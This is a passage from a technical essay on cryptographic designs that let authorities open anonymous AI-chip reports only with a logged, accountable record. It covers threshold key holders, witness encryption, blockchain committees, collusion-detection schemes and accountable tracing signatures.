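Another option is to split the opening key into shares held by five devices, each from a different maker. A hidden flaw in one maker's product would then expose only one share, and opening without a log entry would take three. Using five devices from the same maker would give much less protection, because a single backdoor could expose all five shares.

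The nationality of the devices' makers may matter as much as their skill. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip for encrypted telephones. Each call carried an encrypted field containing the chip's identifier and the key to the call, and government agencies held the parts of a second key that unlocked this field. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, recounts that nobody found a flaw that exposed the encrypted calls. Opposition over the harm to innovation and US exports defeated the chip. Companies expected foreign customers to avoid a product that gave access to the US government but not to their own. Foreign buyers of AI chips might similarly object to devices made only in the United States, although an opening reveals a chip's identity rather than a conversation.

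Publishing the device's software would also help. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system whose key service runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor that can prove which program it is running. Before encrypting anything, a user's device requires inclusion proofs that the service's program and the rules on who may access the data are in a public log. Anyone can rebuild the program from its public source code and compare the result with the log.

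A chip could do the same before sending its first report, and refuse to encrypt its identity for a key service whose software isn't public. Owners could then see the rules under which the service uses the key. An opening log would still need an entry for each use. The 2025 design also doesn't rule out attacks that feed the system fake inputs, or leaks through side channels such as the length of encrypted data or the time a calculation takes.

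### Planning for broken hardware

In *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that the hardware will sometimes fail. The team, which includes Ryan, calls its approach "trust, but verify". Its system uses Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment that researchers have successfully attacked in several ways. Kristoffer Severinsen had earlier implemented Ryan's protocol on SGX, but assumed that the hardware was sound.

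The system uses identity-based encryption, in which people encrypt a message to a name, such as an email address, and a key generator issues the matching key later. Li and colleagues add a random serial number to the name for every message, so each message needs its own key. The recipient has to request that key from the hardware, which issues it only after checking that the request is in the log. A chip could likewise choose a serial number for each report, so that the key for the March report would open only that report.

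To check on the hardware, inspectors pose as ordinary users. They encrypt messages, request keys and look for anything wrong:

- a working key without a log entry;
- a log entry without a key;
- a key that doesn't work.

An inspector could test an opening log by buying a few chips, letting them send reports, and arranging for a court to approve opening some of them. Each of these openings should then appear in the log.

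These tests catch hardware that mishandles the inspectors' own requests, but not hardware that handles those requests properly and secretly makes keys for an agency. Li and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each honest key contains a random number that the requester chose and the hardware never saw. If somebody finds a second working key for the same message with a different number in it, the hardware must have made one of the two by itself. But an agency that uses the second key quietly and then deletes it will probably never be caught.

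Speed isn't a problem at 40 openings a year. With 300,000 entries in the log, Li and colleagues report that decryption takes about 5.5 milliseconds and that a user can identify a malicious decryptor within 69 milliseconds. The 5.5 milliseconds seems to leave out much of the work, because their timings for the individual steps of requesting a key add up to about 66 milliseconds, but even that is negligible. The 69 milliseconds is the time needed to find an improper request in the log, so it doesn't apply to openings that were never logged.

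Li and colleagues also claim that a thief who breaks into the hardware still can't decrypt messages, because the hardware holds only part of each key. But by their own formulas, someone who extracts the hardware's master secret can choose the missing random numbers and calculate a complete working key for any message. The search for second keys would make no sense if this were impossible. For chips, protecting identities even if someone breaks into a device therefore requires splitting the opening key among several devices, so that no single one holds enough to identify a chip.

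### Orders that take effect only on publication

Two proposals tie access to encrypted messages to a public log of orders. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, suggests that a messaging company publish an entry for every interception order it accepts, giving the jurisdiction and a code for the reason. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, investigate whether cryptography alone could make publication impossible to skip.

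In their design, a judge's signature isn't enough to put a warrant into effect. The police must also activate it by posting two things on a public ledger: some facts about the warrant, and a zero-knowledge proof that a judge signed it and that it complies with a policy everyone agreed on beforehand. Three functions set the rules, and each has a natural counterpart for chips:

| Function | What it decides | Possible version for chip reports |
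|---|---|---|
| Policy | Whether the system allows the warrant at all | No order may cover more than 100 reports |
| Transparency | What the public learns about the warrant | The legal basis and the number of reports |
| Scope | Whether the warrant covers a given message | The report comes from the named building and period |

The policy function would prevent some misuse instead of only recording it. If it limited each order to 100 reports, an agency couldn't activate an order for 5,000, even if a judge had signed it. The agency could still split the request into 50 orders, but all 50 would appear in the log.

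Green and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. *Prospective* access covers only messages sent after the warrant takes effect, like a traditional wiretap. *Retrospective* access also covers earlier messages, and the March report requires it.

Prospective access is possible with known cryptography. For chips, it would work like this:

1. A court approves an order for reports from one building, starting on 1 June.
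2. The agency posts the order on the log in encrypted form, with the required facts and the proof.
3. Before each report, every chip downloads the agency's latest post and combines it with its own identity and the details of the report.
4. The agency processes the result. If the order covers the report, it obtains the chip's identity. Otherwise it obtains nothing.

The chips have no information about which reports the order covers, so a smuggler can't get a warning from them. The agency has no master key to misuse, because the reports outside its orders never contained an identity it could decrypt.

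An owner might try to evade a new order by blocking the download, so that the chips keep using an old post. Recipients would therefore have to reject any report based on an outdated post. A bigger obstacle is the general method itself, which Green and colleagues describe as very inefficient. Simpler methods exist if each warrant names its target. A chip order could name its target when the authority is looking for a particular stolen chip and knows its serial number, but not when it wants to find out which chip sent an anonymous report.

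An order that takes effect in June can't open the March report. Authorities may be able to use it to identify chips still reporting from the same building, but because the reports are anonymous, they can't tell whether one of those chips sent the March report. If the smuggler has already moved the chip or switched it off, the order won't help them find it.

### Encrypting to a log entry that doesn't exist yet

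For retrospective access, Green and colleagues use witness encryption, which replaces the usual decryption key with a "witness", the solution to a problem. For example, someone could encrypt a message so that anybody with the solution to a certain sudoku can read it, even if the sender has never solved that sudoku.

The chip would encrypt its identity in March to a problem that nobody could solve until the authority followed the rules. To decrypt the report in June, the authority would need all of the following:

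- an order with a valid court signature;
- evidence that the order complies with the policy and covers this report;
- a proof from the log that the order's public entry is there.

No one would hold an opening key, so there would be nothing to steal. The log wouldn't hold any secrets either.

The chip needs *extractable* witness encryption, which guarantees that anyone who can decrypt the message knows a solution to the problem. Basic witness encryption guarantees secrecy only if the problem has no solution, and this problem always has one, because the judge's valid signature exists as a number even if the judge never computes it. Green and colleagues cite a 2014 result suggesting that an extractable version that works for every kind of problem is unlikely to exist.

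They also prove that better design can't avoid the difficulty. A secure retrospective system must keep the police and the judge, even working together, from learning anything about a message until they have completed the public steps. Any system that does this can itself serve as a form of extractable witness encryption, at least for this one kind of problem. Sending a message encrypts it, and the full record of the completed steps is the witness that decrypts it. If the police could read the message without such a record, they would have bypassed the public steps, and the system would not be secure.

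Retrospective access could still be possible, because extractable witness encryption may exist for particular, simple problems, and a log run by a single operator could be simple enough. But that operator could then secretly produce a proof of publication for an entry that nobody else can see. Green and colleagues conclude that a retrospective system with meaningful security is impractical with known techniques. Trusted devices can avoid this problem because they add a protected key that the police and the courts don't control, which the proof leaves out.

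Green and colleagues stress that they aren't proposing a system for real use, and they leave open whether governments should have such access. Monteiro argues that security can't settle that question. Critics of government access have mostly objected that it makes everybody's data less safe, and this objection would no longer hold if the new protocols worked. Chip owners could likewise accept that nobody can open their reports secretly and still object to a government identifying their chips.

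### Making the authority publish evidence against itself

In *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs*, Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) require less from the entry. It has to show that the decryption took place and who did it, but not that a court approved it. They call this evidence a self-incriminating proof.

They first consider a scheme in which decrypting a message forces the key's owner to produce such a proof, but not to publish it. They find this of little use, since the owner can delete the proof straight away. Their stronger scheme uses a blockchain, a public log that many computers maintain together. For a chip report, it would work as follows:

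1. The chip picks a random number, d, and attaches it to the report. It then encrypts its identity so that decryption requires the authority's signature on d and a later version of the blockchain that contains this signature.
2. To open the report, the authority signs d and publishes the signature on the blockchain.
3. The authority waits until enough new blocks have followed.
4. It uses the signature and the longer blockchain to decrypt the identity.

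The published signature serves as proof because the authority can't deny having made it, and nobody can frame the authority by forging one without its signing key. The signature reveals nothing about the chip's identity, because d is random.

But d reveals to the smuggler, as well as to honest owners, which report the authority opened. An authority that needs secrecy during an investigation would want a variant that at first publishes only a commitment to d.

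Chiang and colleagues use a proof-of-stake blockchain rather than a proof-of-work one such as Bitcoin's. In a proof-of-work blockchain, computers compete to add blocks by doing large amounts of calculation. An attacker could privately generate a series of blocks, include the signature in them, and use this fake continuation to decrypt the report. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, people add blocks in proportion to the coins they hold, so a convincing continuation needs signatures from people who own a large share of the coins.

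That protection could weaken as reports age. People who held coins in March 2027 may have sold them by 2037 and have little reason to guard their old signing keys. Someone who bought enough of those keys could try to build a private continuation of the blockchain from 2027. Some blockchains counter this by having participants erase old keys regularly, but chip owners would have to trust that most participants did so.

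### A committee in place of witness encryption

The scheme of Chiang and colleagues also needs extractable witness encryption, so they use a substitute from *Storing and Retrieving Secrets on a Blockchain* (Goyal, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2020). The substitute replaces the missing encryption with a committee of blockchain participants. The sender splits a secret into shares and gives one to each member. Anyone who wants the secret must publish a zero-knowledge proof that they have met the condition for its release. The members check the proof and release their shares. Because participants come and go, Goyal and colleagues use a form of secret sharing that lets the committee replace its shares with new ones and pass them on to new members.

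This can work for the March report, since the June committee would hold shares derived from the March committee's shares. But storing every report's secret separately would be wasteful. If each of the 200,000 chips sent one report a day, the committee would have to store 73 million secrets from a single year and pass them all on whenever its membership changed. Chiang and colleagues mention a more efficient option, in which the committee holds shares of one decryption key that covers many messages.

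But a committee that holds shares of a decryption key is still a group of key holders, and the design is secure only as long as most members are honest.

Chiang and colleagues make secret cooperation harder by choosing the members at random and keeping them anonymous, even from each other. Members who want to cheat can then hardly find one another without a public announcement that others would notice. An outsider could still advertise a bribe openly and let members reply in private. Chiang and colleagues suggest making the committee so large that bribing enough members costs too much, but leave calculating the size to later work.

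Anonymity also has a legal drawback. A court can question five known key holders under oath, fine them or imprison them, but it can't do any of this to committee members whom nobody can identify. The protection would therefore have to come almost entirely from the difficulty of organising a conspiracy.

### Newer constructions

Research since then hasn't produced a practical form of extractable witness encryption. *Achieving Blockchain-Secured Cryptographic Primitives from Signature-Based Witness Encryption* (Stambler, 2025) notes that there is still no construction without idealised assumptions, and avoids the need for one by combining two more limited kinds of witness encryption. With this method, someone can encrypt a secret so that decryption depends on the state of the blockchain's next block.

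It would suit the March report poorly, because that report's condition might be met in any block over the following years. The abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) also calls the construction impractical, partly because the blockchain's participants would have to sign its state bit by bit.

Progress on committees looks more useful. *How a Blockchain Can Keep Many Secrets* (2023), a conference talk, presents a way for a blockchain's computers to jointly derive decryption keys for identity-based encryption. An opening log could combine this method with Li and colleagues' serial numbers. Each chip would encrypt its identity to the report's serial number, and the blockchain's computers would derive the key for that number only after the log entry appeared. The computers wouldn't need to store anything for each report. Owners would still have to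 trust that not too many of the computers' operators would secretly derive keys.

The options differ most in what they ask chip owners to trust:

| Method | Could it open the March report in June? | What owners must trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed devices for five key holders | Yes | That no three devices have flaws or backdoors | Prototypes of a single device exist |
| Orders that cover only later reports | No | The cryptography and the public log | Known in principle, but very inefficient |
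| Extractable witness encryption | Yes | Unproven assumptions and the public log | No practical construction |
| Blockchain committee | Yes | That most members are honest | Research designs |

Sealed devices from several makers look like the most realistic choice for a system that had to start in the next few years. They can open old reports, they leave the ElGamal encryption in the chips unchanged, and the parts already exist. Witnesses and fresh signatures can keep them on the public log. Their weakness is that a state with physical access to three of them would have years to try to break them.

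A simpler change would strengthen any of the shared-key designs. *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that traces who first sent an abusive message. It divides the power to trace among separate organisations, so nobody can misuse it as long as one participant is honest. In the paper's tests, it performed about as well as systems without this protection.

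An opening authority could follow the same principle by requiring all five key holders for every opening instead of any three. One honest key holder, perhaps a civil liberties group or a trade association of chip owners, could then block an opening until the entry was in the log. Two honest key holders can't do that under the three-of-five rule, because the other three can go ahead without them.

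However, any one key holder could also block a proper opening by refusing, going bankrupt or losing their device. A four-of-five rule is a compromise, because the system would survive the loss of one key holder, and any two could still enforce the log entry by refusing to take part without one.

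## Catching key holders who open a report in secret together

Requiring more key holders for each opening makes a conspiracy harder to arrange but doesn't expose one that succeeds. In the invented example, any three of the five key holders can still open a report secretly if none of them talks. Several designs are therefore meant to leave at least one of the three with proof of the secret opening.

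### Opening a report without creating evidence

Key holders who secretly open a report in the ordinary way give each other evidence of their involvement. Each sends a partial result to whoever combines the results. A careful recipient also asks for a proof that each result is correct, because one wrong result would produce a meaningless identity. Only someone with the sender's key share could have made that proof, so a recipient who saves it can later show that the sender took part.

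The conspirators can avoid this with secure multiparty computation, a set of methods for calculating something from several parties' secret inputs while revealing only the answer. The courts that added up their openings with secret shares used a simple version. More elaborate versions can handle any calculation, including decryption, so the three key holders can enter their key shares and learn the chip's identity while exchanging only random-looking numbers. Those numbers prove little because any of the key holders could have made them up.

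They can also choose to learn less than the identity. The calculation could reveal only whether the report came from a particular company, or give the answer to only one of the three.

Signing the key shares doesn't stop holders from colluding undetected. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) considers a system in which whoever hands out the shares signs each one, so that possessing another holder's signed share proves a leak. A conspirator could remove the signature before passing the share on, or use the share only inside a joint computation.

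### A search that someone must run alone

Computing a hash jointly takes orders of magnitude longer than computing it on a single machine, because a hash function has no algebraic structure that would offer a shortcut. Chiang and colleagues, who also designed the scheme that forces a decryptor to publish evidence on a blockchain, use this slowness in a second scheme, which is for groups of key holders and needs no blockchain.

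For a chip report, the scheme would work like this:

1. The chip picks a long random string, s, and a shorter random value, z, which isn't secret.
2. It runs a search. It puts one candidate number after another through a long chain of hashes together with s and z, and keeps the candidates whose result begins with enough zeros. It stops when it has a fixed number of them.
3. It sends z and a ciphertext with three parts.

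| Part | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | A commitment to s and the chip's identity | Lets someone prove later that they learned both |
| c₂ | s, encrypted so that any three key holders can decrypt it together | Starts the opening |
| c₃ | The identity, masked with a hash of s and the search results | Hides the identity until someone repeats the search |

(These parts aren't the two ElGamal values, although c₂ could use ElGamal encryption.)

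To open the report, three key holders decrypt c₂ to get s, repeat the search and remove the mask from c₃. They could keep s hidden from each other only by running the whole search as a joint computation. The scheme's designers assume this is too slow, so at least one of the key holders has to see s.

Anyone who sees s and completes the search can also open the commitment, because the commitment's random number is a hash of s and the search results. They can then create a zero-knowledge proof that they know what c₁ contains and hold one of the five key shares.

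### What the proof shows

The proof shows that somebody opened this particular report, but not who. It is consistent with any of the five key shares, so the two key holders who didn't take part look as guilty as the three who did. This makes a whistleblower somewhat harder to identify, although investigators may have few people to suspect.

The proof also doesn't show that the opening was improper, because a lawful opening produces the same proof. It becomes evidence of misconduct only if the log has no matching entry. If each entry contains a commitment to the report it covers, the key holders could clear themselves by proving that the report matches one of the entries, without revealing which. If they failed to do so, that would be strong evidence that they opened the report without logging it.

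The participant who learns the proof doesn't have to publish it. All three may be dishonest, and Chiang and colleagues rely on each fearing that another will leak the proof. The conspirators can reduce that risk by giving s only to the member they trust most.

Key holders could also be falsely accused of opening a report in secret. The scheme stops outsiders from forging a proof, and it stops one or two key holders from forging one for a report that somebody else created. But the sender of a report already knows s and the identity. If a chip's owner could extract s from the chip, the owner and an ally among the key holders could produce a valid proof for a report that nobody had opened. A trade association of chip owners would be an obvious ally, though it is otherwise a good candidate for a key holder. The chip should therefore erase s as soon as it has sent the report.

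The conspirators could also skip joint computation and give all their key shares to one member. To discourage this, Chiang and colleagues have the setup publish a commitment to each key share, made with a random number derived from that share. Anyone who learns a share can then prove that it leaked, and this proof does identify the holder. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain that pays out money automatically) could let anyone with a leaked share claim its holder's deposit.

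### Old reports give conspirators time

The scheme suits secrets that soon lose their value. Chiang and colleagues suggest using it, for example, to hide blockchain transactions until the blockchain has recorded them, so that nobody can profit by trading ahead of them. But a stored chip report may still be worth opening ten years later.

Time matters because the security proof assumes a limit on how many rounds of messages the conspirators can exchange. The chain of hashes passes over s many times, and there must be fewer rounds than passes. With more rounds, the conspirators could each hold a different piece of s and send the intermediate results from machine to machine. Nobody would see the whole string, so nobody could create the proof.

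Suppose the chain makes a million passes, each pass takes two messages, and each message takes 50 milliseconds. The conspirators would need about 28 hours, and could test many candidates at once. A 28-hour wait is far too long for someone trying to trade ahead of a transaction, but it wouldn't stop someone from opening last year's chip report.

Making the chain longer adds a lot of computation, because the chip has to run the same search for every report it sends. The scheme would also be hard to combine with a group signature, because the chip's proof that the encrypted identity is its own would have to cover the search as well.

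### Evidence that a judge can act on

In Dziembowski and colleagues' design, secret sharing with snitching, a conspirator can prove to a judge that a particular key holder misbehaved. The judge can be a smart contract that holds a deposit from every key holder and confiscates the culprit's. It can also be a public notice board, if the key holders have reputations to lose.

The simplest version has two key holders, Alice and Bob, and a dealer who wants them to keep a secret:

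1. Alice and Bob each pick a long random number and keep it to themselves. The dealer picks a short one, Y.
2. The three use a joint computation to combine Alice's and Bob's numbers into a single number, X, and to hash X together with Y. They give the hash to the judge. Nobody has seen X.
3. They repeat this many times with new numbers. The dealer masks the secret using one bit from each Y and gives the result to Alice and Bob.

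To recover the secret, someone has to learn the X values and try every possible Y until the hashes match. Say Bob gives Alice his numbers to do this. Alice now has an X and a Y that produce one of the judge's hashes. She could have this pair only if Bob gave away his number. She sends it to the judge, who checks it by computing one hash and fines Bob. If Bob hadn't leaked anything, even Alice and the dealer together couldn't frame him, because they wouldn't know his number.

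For larger groups in which only some holders have to take part, Dziembowski and colleagues run the two-party version for every pair of holders.

The main cost is the search for the Y values. From their formulas, a proper recovery in the version where every holder takes part needs roughly eight times as many ordinary hashes as the conspirators could compute jointly. Suppose one machine computes ten million hashes a second, and a joint computation manages 100:

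| Time available to the conspirators | Hashes they could compute jointly | Time for a proper recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 360,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| One year | 3.2 billion | 42 minutes |
| Ten years | 32 billion | 7 hours |

Seven hours per opening would be tolerable at 40 openings a year. But a state could run a thousand joint computations at once. To offset that, a proper recovery would need 7,000 hours on one machine, or a thousand machines.

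Handing out the secrets would also take a lot of computation. With five key holders and a typical security level of 128, each secret takes 3,200 jointly computed hashes. If each of the 200,000 chips sent one report a day, and every report contained its own secret, the key holders would need to run 74 joint computations at once, around the clock, at the assumed speed.

In a follow-up, Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) spare honest parties the burden of computing hashes jointly. They also defend against a stronger attack, in which conspirators who distrust each other leak the secret with the help of a third party they all trust, such as a smart contract.

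Key holders can still easily hide an unauthorized opening if a lawful one follows. Evidence of the first opening counts only until someone lawfully recovers the secret, since after that anybody might know it. Three key holders could therefore open a report in secret, see whether it was interesting, and then ask a court for an order. After the official opening, a participant who kept evidence of the earlier one can no longer use it.

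### Rewarding the first to report

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about how the conspirators work together, whether through joint computation, on a rented server or by meeting in person. In the simplest version, the first party to prove that it knows the secret wins a reward, and everyone else pays a penalty. Each conspirator therefore has to worry that another will prove it first.

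For chips, each report would have to encrypt a long random code along with the chip's identity. With only 200,000 possible identities, a key holder might otherwise win the reward by guessing.

The simple version punishes innocent key holders. If three of the five key holders open a report and one of them claims the reward, the penalty falls on the other two conspirators and on the two key holders who did nothing. The judge can't tell them apart, because any three of the five could have been responsible.

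Gong and colleagues solve this by allowing only certain combinations. Suppose there are seven key holders, numbered 1 to 7, and only these trios can open a report:

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

Any two key holders appear together in exactly one trio, so if key holders 2 and 4 prove that they know the secret, the third conspirator must be 6. Further rules cover several trios conspiring at once. Innocent key holders are safe even if two others are malicious and willing to act against their own interests.

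The arrangement deters conspiracies only if none of the seven key holders is malicious. It also fails more easily than an ordinary three-of-seven rule. If key holders 1, 2 and 3 are all unavailable, the other four can't open anything, whereas under the ordinary rule it would take five absences to block every opening.

### When conspirators sign a contract of their own

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that conspirators will know about the reward and can plan around it. Before they start, they can each pay a deposit into a smart contract of their own that punishes them if anyone reports. The paper calls this smart collusion.

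Suppose three key holders must all take part in an opening, and a competitor offers each of them $10 million for a rival's identity. Under rules that Kelkar and colleagues propose, each has already deposited $12 million with the judge. If exactly one of them reports the opening, that person receives all three deposits. If two or three report it, all three lose their deposits and nobody gets a reward.

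The table gives each person's total gain or loss in millions of dollars, including the bribe. In the last column, the conspirators have also put $25 million each into a private contract that destroys all the money if anybody reports:

| Outcome | Judge's rules alone | With the private contract |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports | +10 each | +10 each |
| One person reports | +34 for the reporter, −2 for each of the others | +9 for the reporter, −27 for each of the others |
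| Two or three report | −2 each | −27 each |

Under the judge's rules alone, silence can't last, because any of the three can raise their gain from 10 to 34 by reporting. The other two would then lose 2 each, so they would have done better to refuse the bribe. With the private contract, anyone who reports ends up with 9 instead of 10, so all three keep quiet.

Reporting anonymously makes no difference, because the private contract destroys all the deposits no matter who reported. Kelkar and colleagues prove that conspirators with large enough private deposits can defeat any reward system this way, even when the evidence identifies all of them.

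Smaller private deposits can also keep the conspiracy profitable. The three could agree that one of them will report, collect the reward and pay the other two a little over $2 million each, the minimum they need to profit. A private deposit of just over $4 million guarantees that payment. But this plan still reveals the opening, which is the purpose of an opening log. To keep the opening secret as well, the conspirators need private deposits of about $24 million each, twice what they placed with the judge.

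That factor of two comes from the number of conspirators minus one, so rewards work much better in large groups. In Kelkar and colleagues' example of 1,000 participants, an extra $1,000 from each would force conspirators to put up private deposits of about a million dollars each. An opening authority with five key holders gets little of this benefit.

If only three of the five key holders are needed to open a report, the two who refuse to join a secret opening also lose their deposits under the judge's rules. Evidence that identifies the conspirators could prevent this, but the proof in Chiang and colleagues' scheme doesn't identify anyone. Honest organisations may therefore be reluctant to become key holders.

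Rewards are more promising when key holders sell openings to outsiders. A key holder can leave a deposit with the judge for as long as it serves in that role, but a competitor who buys a single opening won't want to leave money in a private contract forever. Once the key holders return the buyer's private deposit, the buyer can report them and collect the reward. Kelkar and colleagues show that this can deter key holders from secretly selling to occasional buyers, provided that the buyers receive something they can use as proof.

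The judge also needs to know roughly what opening a report is worth, because a deposit smaller than the bribe may not deter anybody. Kelkar and colleagues say that the value of decryption in general could be arbitrarily large. They suggest treating the deposits as insurance, where customers state how much they could lose and the key holders deposit enough to cover it. A chip owner could estimate the damage if a rival learned its expansion plans, but an intelligence agency might value the same information far more highly than the owner does.

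### Tracing a key that someone sold

Key holders could also sell the ability to open reports. A buyer with a working decryption program could unmask chips for years without asking anybody. Boneh, Partap and Rotem note in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that in existing systems, a group large enough to decrypt can profit without any risk by selling a key that reveals nothing about who made it.

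Their remedy is to give each key holder a share that leaves a recognisable mark on any program built from it. An investigator who obtains the program can feed it test messages and identify at least some of the sellers from its answers, without looking inside. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024) deals with a related case, where the holders offering their shares for sale are too few to recover the secret by themselves. In the chip example, two key holders might sell their shares to a buyer who needs only one more.

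Tracing works only if an investigator obtains the program. If three key holders keep their shares and answer a customer's questions by joint computation, there is no program to find. Dziembowski and colleagues note that research on tracing doesn't cover this attack. But tracing doesn't depend on hashes being slow to compute jointly, so it stays useful if joint computation becomes faster.

Someone must also hold the tracing key. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025) observe in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* that tracing in the schemes of Boneh and colleagues remains centralised. If the opening authority held the key, it would control the evidence against its own members. A court or an auditor would be a better choice, and a method that let anyone trace a program would be better still.

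*Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) studies how to identify many of the sellers instead of only one. If three key holders are sellers, a scheme that catches only one leaves the other two in place.

### When the key holders are governments

Most of these designs assume that conspirators distrust each other and care about money. Neither may be true of government key holders.

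Government agencies may trust each other completely. Dziembowski and colleagues state that their scheme offers no security if a single adversary controls enough holders to recover the secret, since that adversary has no one to betray. Three agencies that answer to the same minister come close to being a single adversary. They could put their key shares on one machine, and the official who ran it would learn the proof of collusion and delete it.

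Fines may not deter government agencies either. If an agency pays its deposit from public funds, losing it costs nothing to the officials who approved the opening. A fine paid to the treasury only moves money from one government account to another. A government can also refuse to place a deposit, or pass a law that protects its agencies from the judge's decisions. Public exposure is probably a stronger threat, at least in countries where the press and the courts can follow up.

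The law can also discourage conspirators from reporting a secret opening, as their private contract would. If an agency classifies the opening, an employee who reports it may face prison, which few people would risk for any reward. The government doesn't need to collect deposits in advance, because that threat already exists. A private company that serves as a key holder might also receive an order to take part and keep quiet, in which case fining it would punish it for obeying the law.

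The proofs could still help an employee who is willing to risk leaking one. An agency can dismiss a leaked memo as a forgery, but anyone can check a cryptographic proof. However, creating a proof in Chiang and colleagues' scheme requires a key share, which staff can't get if the shares are inside sealed devices. The devices would have to create a proof at every opening and give it to their operators.

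The choice of key holders therefore matters more than the size of the deposits. With a three-of-five rule, no group whose members fully trust each other, or that one government can command, should hold more than two of the five key shares. Every opening would then need at least one participant with a reason to keep evidence against the others. Two agencies from one country, two from another and a civil liberties group from a third would meet this condition. But if the first two countries are close allies that routinely share intelligence, their four agencies may act as a single group.

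## Letting a chip's owner check afterwards whether it was traceable

Even key holders who distrust each other can open any report if enough of them agree. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) starts from the premise that nobody should hold a key that opens everything. It proposes accountable tracing signatures, which are group signatures where the authority must choose in advance whose signatures it will be able to open.

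Each chip could receive a new certificate every month, which would either let the authority trace the chip or not. The chip and its owner wouldn't be able to tell which kind they had. Later, the authority would have to reveal which kind it was, and the owner could check the answer.

If a chip's certificate was untraceable, no group of key holders can open that month's reports, with or without a log entry. The evidence also exists from the day the authority issues the certificate, so it doesn't depend on anyone filing an opening record.

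### Two keys that look alike

The design needs key-oblivious encryption, a way to disguise a public key so that nobody can tell which key it came from, although the original secret key still works. Kohlweiss and Miers build it from ElGamal, the method that hides a chip's identity in many group signatures. A public key is a pair of numbers (A, B), where B = Aˣ and *x* is the secret key. To disguise the pair, the authority picks a random number *r* and raises both numbers to that power:

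(A, B) → (Aʳ, Bʳ)

The same *x* still connects the two numbers, because Bʳ = (Aʳ)ˣ. A chip that holds the disguised pair picks its own random number *s* and encrypts its identity as

C = (Aʳ)ˢ and D = (Bʳ)ˢ · ID

The authority decrypts this in the usual way, by dividing D by Cˣ, and doesn't need *r* or *s*.

The system has two starting keys, a tracing key whose secret the authority knows and a blank key whose secret nobody may know. One way to ensure that nobody knows the blank key's secret is to derive the key from the hash of a public phrase, as with the starting value *h* in a Pedersen commitment.

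The small-number arithmetic used earlier for sealed orders (remainders after dividing by 23) shows the difference. The tracing key's secret is 3. The authority picks *r* = 4, and a chip with identity 12 picks *s* = 5:

| | Traceable certificate | Untraceable certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting key | (2, 8) | (2, 13) |
| Disguised key in the certificate | (16, 2) | (16, 18) |
| Encrypted identity | (6, 16) | (6, 13) |
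| Result when the authority decrypts | 12 | 4 |

The 4 is meaningless. With full-sized numbers, the result would almost certainly match no registered chip.

To check a certificate afterwards, the owner needs *r* and the authority's statement of which starting key it used. To claim that it used the blank key, an authority that issued (16, 2) would need a power that turns 2 into 16 and 13 into 2. Only the fourth power turns 2 into 16, and 13⁴ leaves a remainder of 18, not 2. The disguise is perfectly binding, like ElGamal encryption, so no amount of computing power would help the authority.

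It isn't perfectly hiding, though. With numbers this small, an owner could try every possible secret and find that 16³ leaves a remainder of 2. With full-sized numbers, the owner would have to solve the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem to tell the two kinds of certificate apart, and nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer.

### One chip from enrolment to the later check

A chip's month would go like this:

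1. **Enrolment.** On 1 March the chip sends the authority its permanent public key. The authority chooses a starting key, disguises it and signs the result together with the chip's public key and the month. The chip receives this as its certificate, and the authority keeps *r*.
2. **Signing.** On 3 March the chip creates a key pair for a single report and signs the new public key with its permanent key. It encrypts its identity and this signature with the disguised key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that it did all this correctly and holds a valid certificate for March. The single-use key then signs the whole report.
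3. **Opening.** The authority decrypts the identity. If the certificate was traceable, it obtains the chip's public key and the chip's own signature. Anyone can check that signature, so the authority can't pin the report on another chip.
4. **The later check.** The authority reveals *r* and the starting key. The owner repeats the disguise and compares the result with the certificate.

The recipient of a report sees the month but not the disguised key, which stays inside the proof. Because the authority signs the certificate, a smuggler can't substitute a disguised blank key, and the authority can't later accuse the owner of altering the certificate.

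Kohlweiss and Miers add two guarantees to those of an ordinary group signature. The authority can't both trace a member and prove that it didn't, even if it controls everything except the public setup. During the period, members can't tell whether they are traceable. The second guarantee protects investigations, since a smuggler who knew a chip was traceable would switch it off.

The design also limits the damage if someone steals the tracing key. If 40 of the 200,000 chips in the invented example are traceable in March, the thief can open only those 40 chips' March reports. The office that issues certificates has to be online constantly, while the tracing key is rarely needed, so Kohlweiss and Miers allow one body to issue certificates and another to hold the key. An intruder who broke into the issuing office would then learn which chips were traceable but couldn't open their reports. An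 intruder who controlled both bodies could make every chip traceable from the next renewal onwards, and owners would find out only afterwards.

### When suspicion comes after the report

In this basic version, known as forward tracing, the authority chooses before the chip makes its report. Kohlweiss and Miers compare it to putting a GPS tracker on a car, which shows only where the car goes after the tracker is attached.

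That is a serious drawback for the report of 3 March, which drew suspicion only in June. If the chip had an untraceable certificate in March, the report can never be opened, even if a court and all five key holders agree. The inspector can ask for a traceable certificate at the next renewal, on 1 July, but only for a chip the inspector can name, and the March report doesn't identify its chip.

The authority could make some chips traceable as a precaution. If it picked a random tenth of them every month, it would have a one-in-ten chance of being able to open the March report. But about 72 per cent of chips would be traceable for at least one month of the year, and most owners would eventually learn that theirs had been traceable.

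Forward tracing works better when the authority has a list of suspects before the reports arrive. For example, the authority could make every chip sold through a suspicious reseller traceable, then try to open all the reports from one data centre. It would identify only the reseller's chips, and the other customers would stay anonymous.

### Reaching earlier reports

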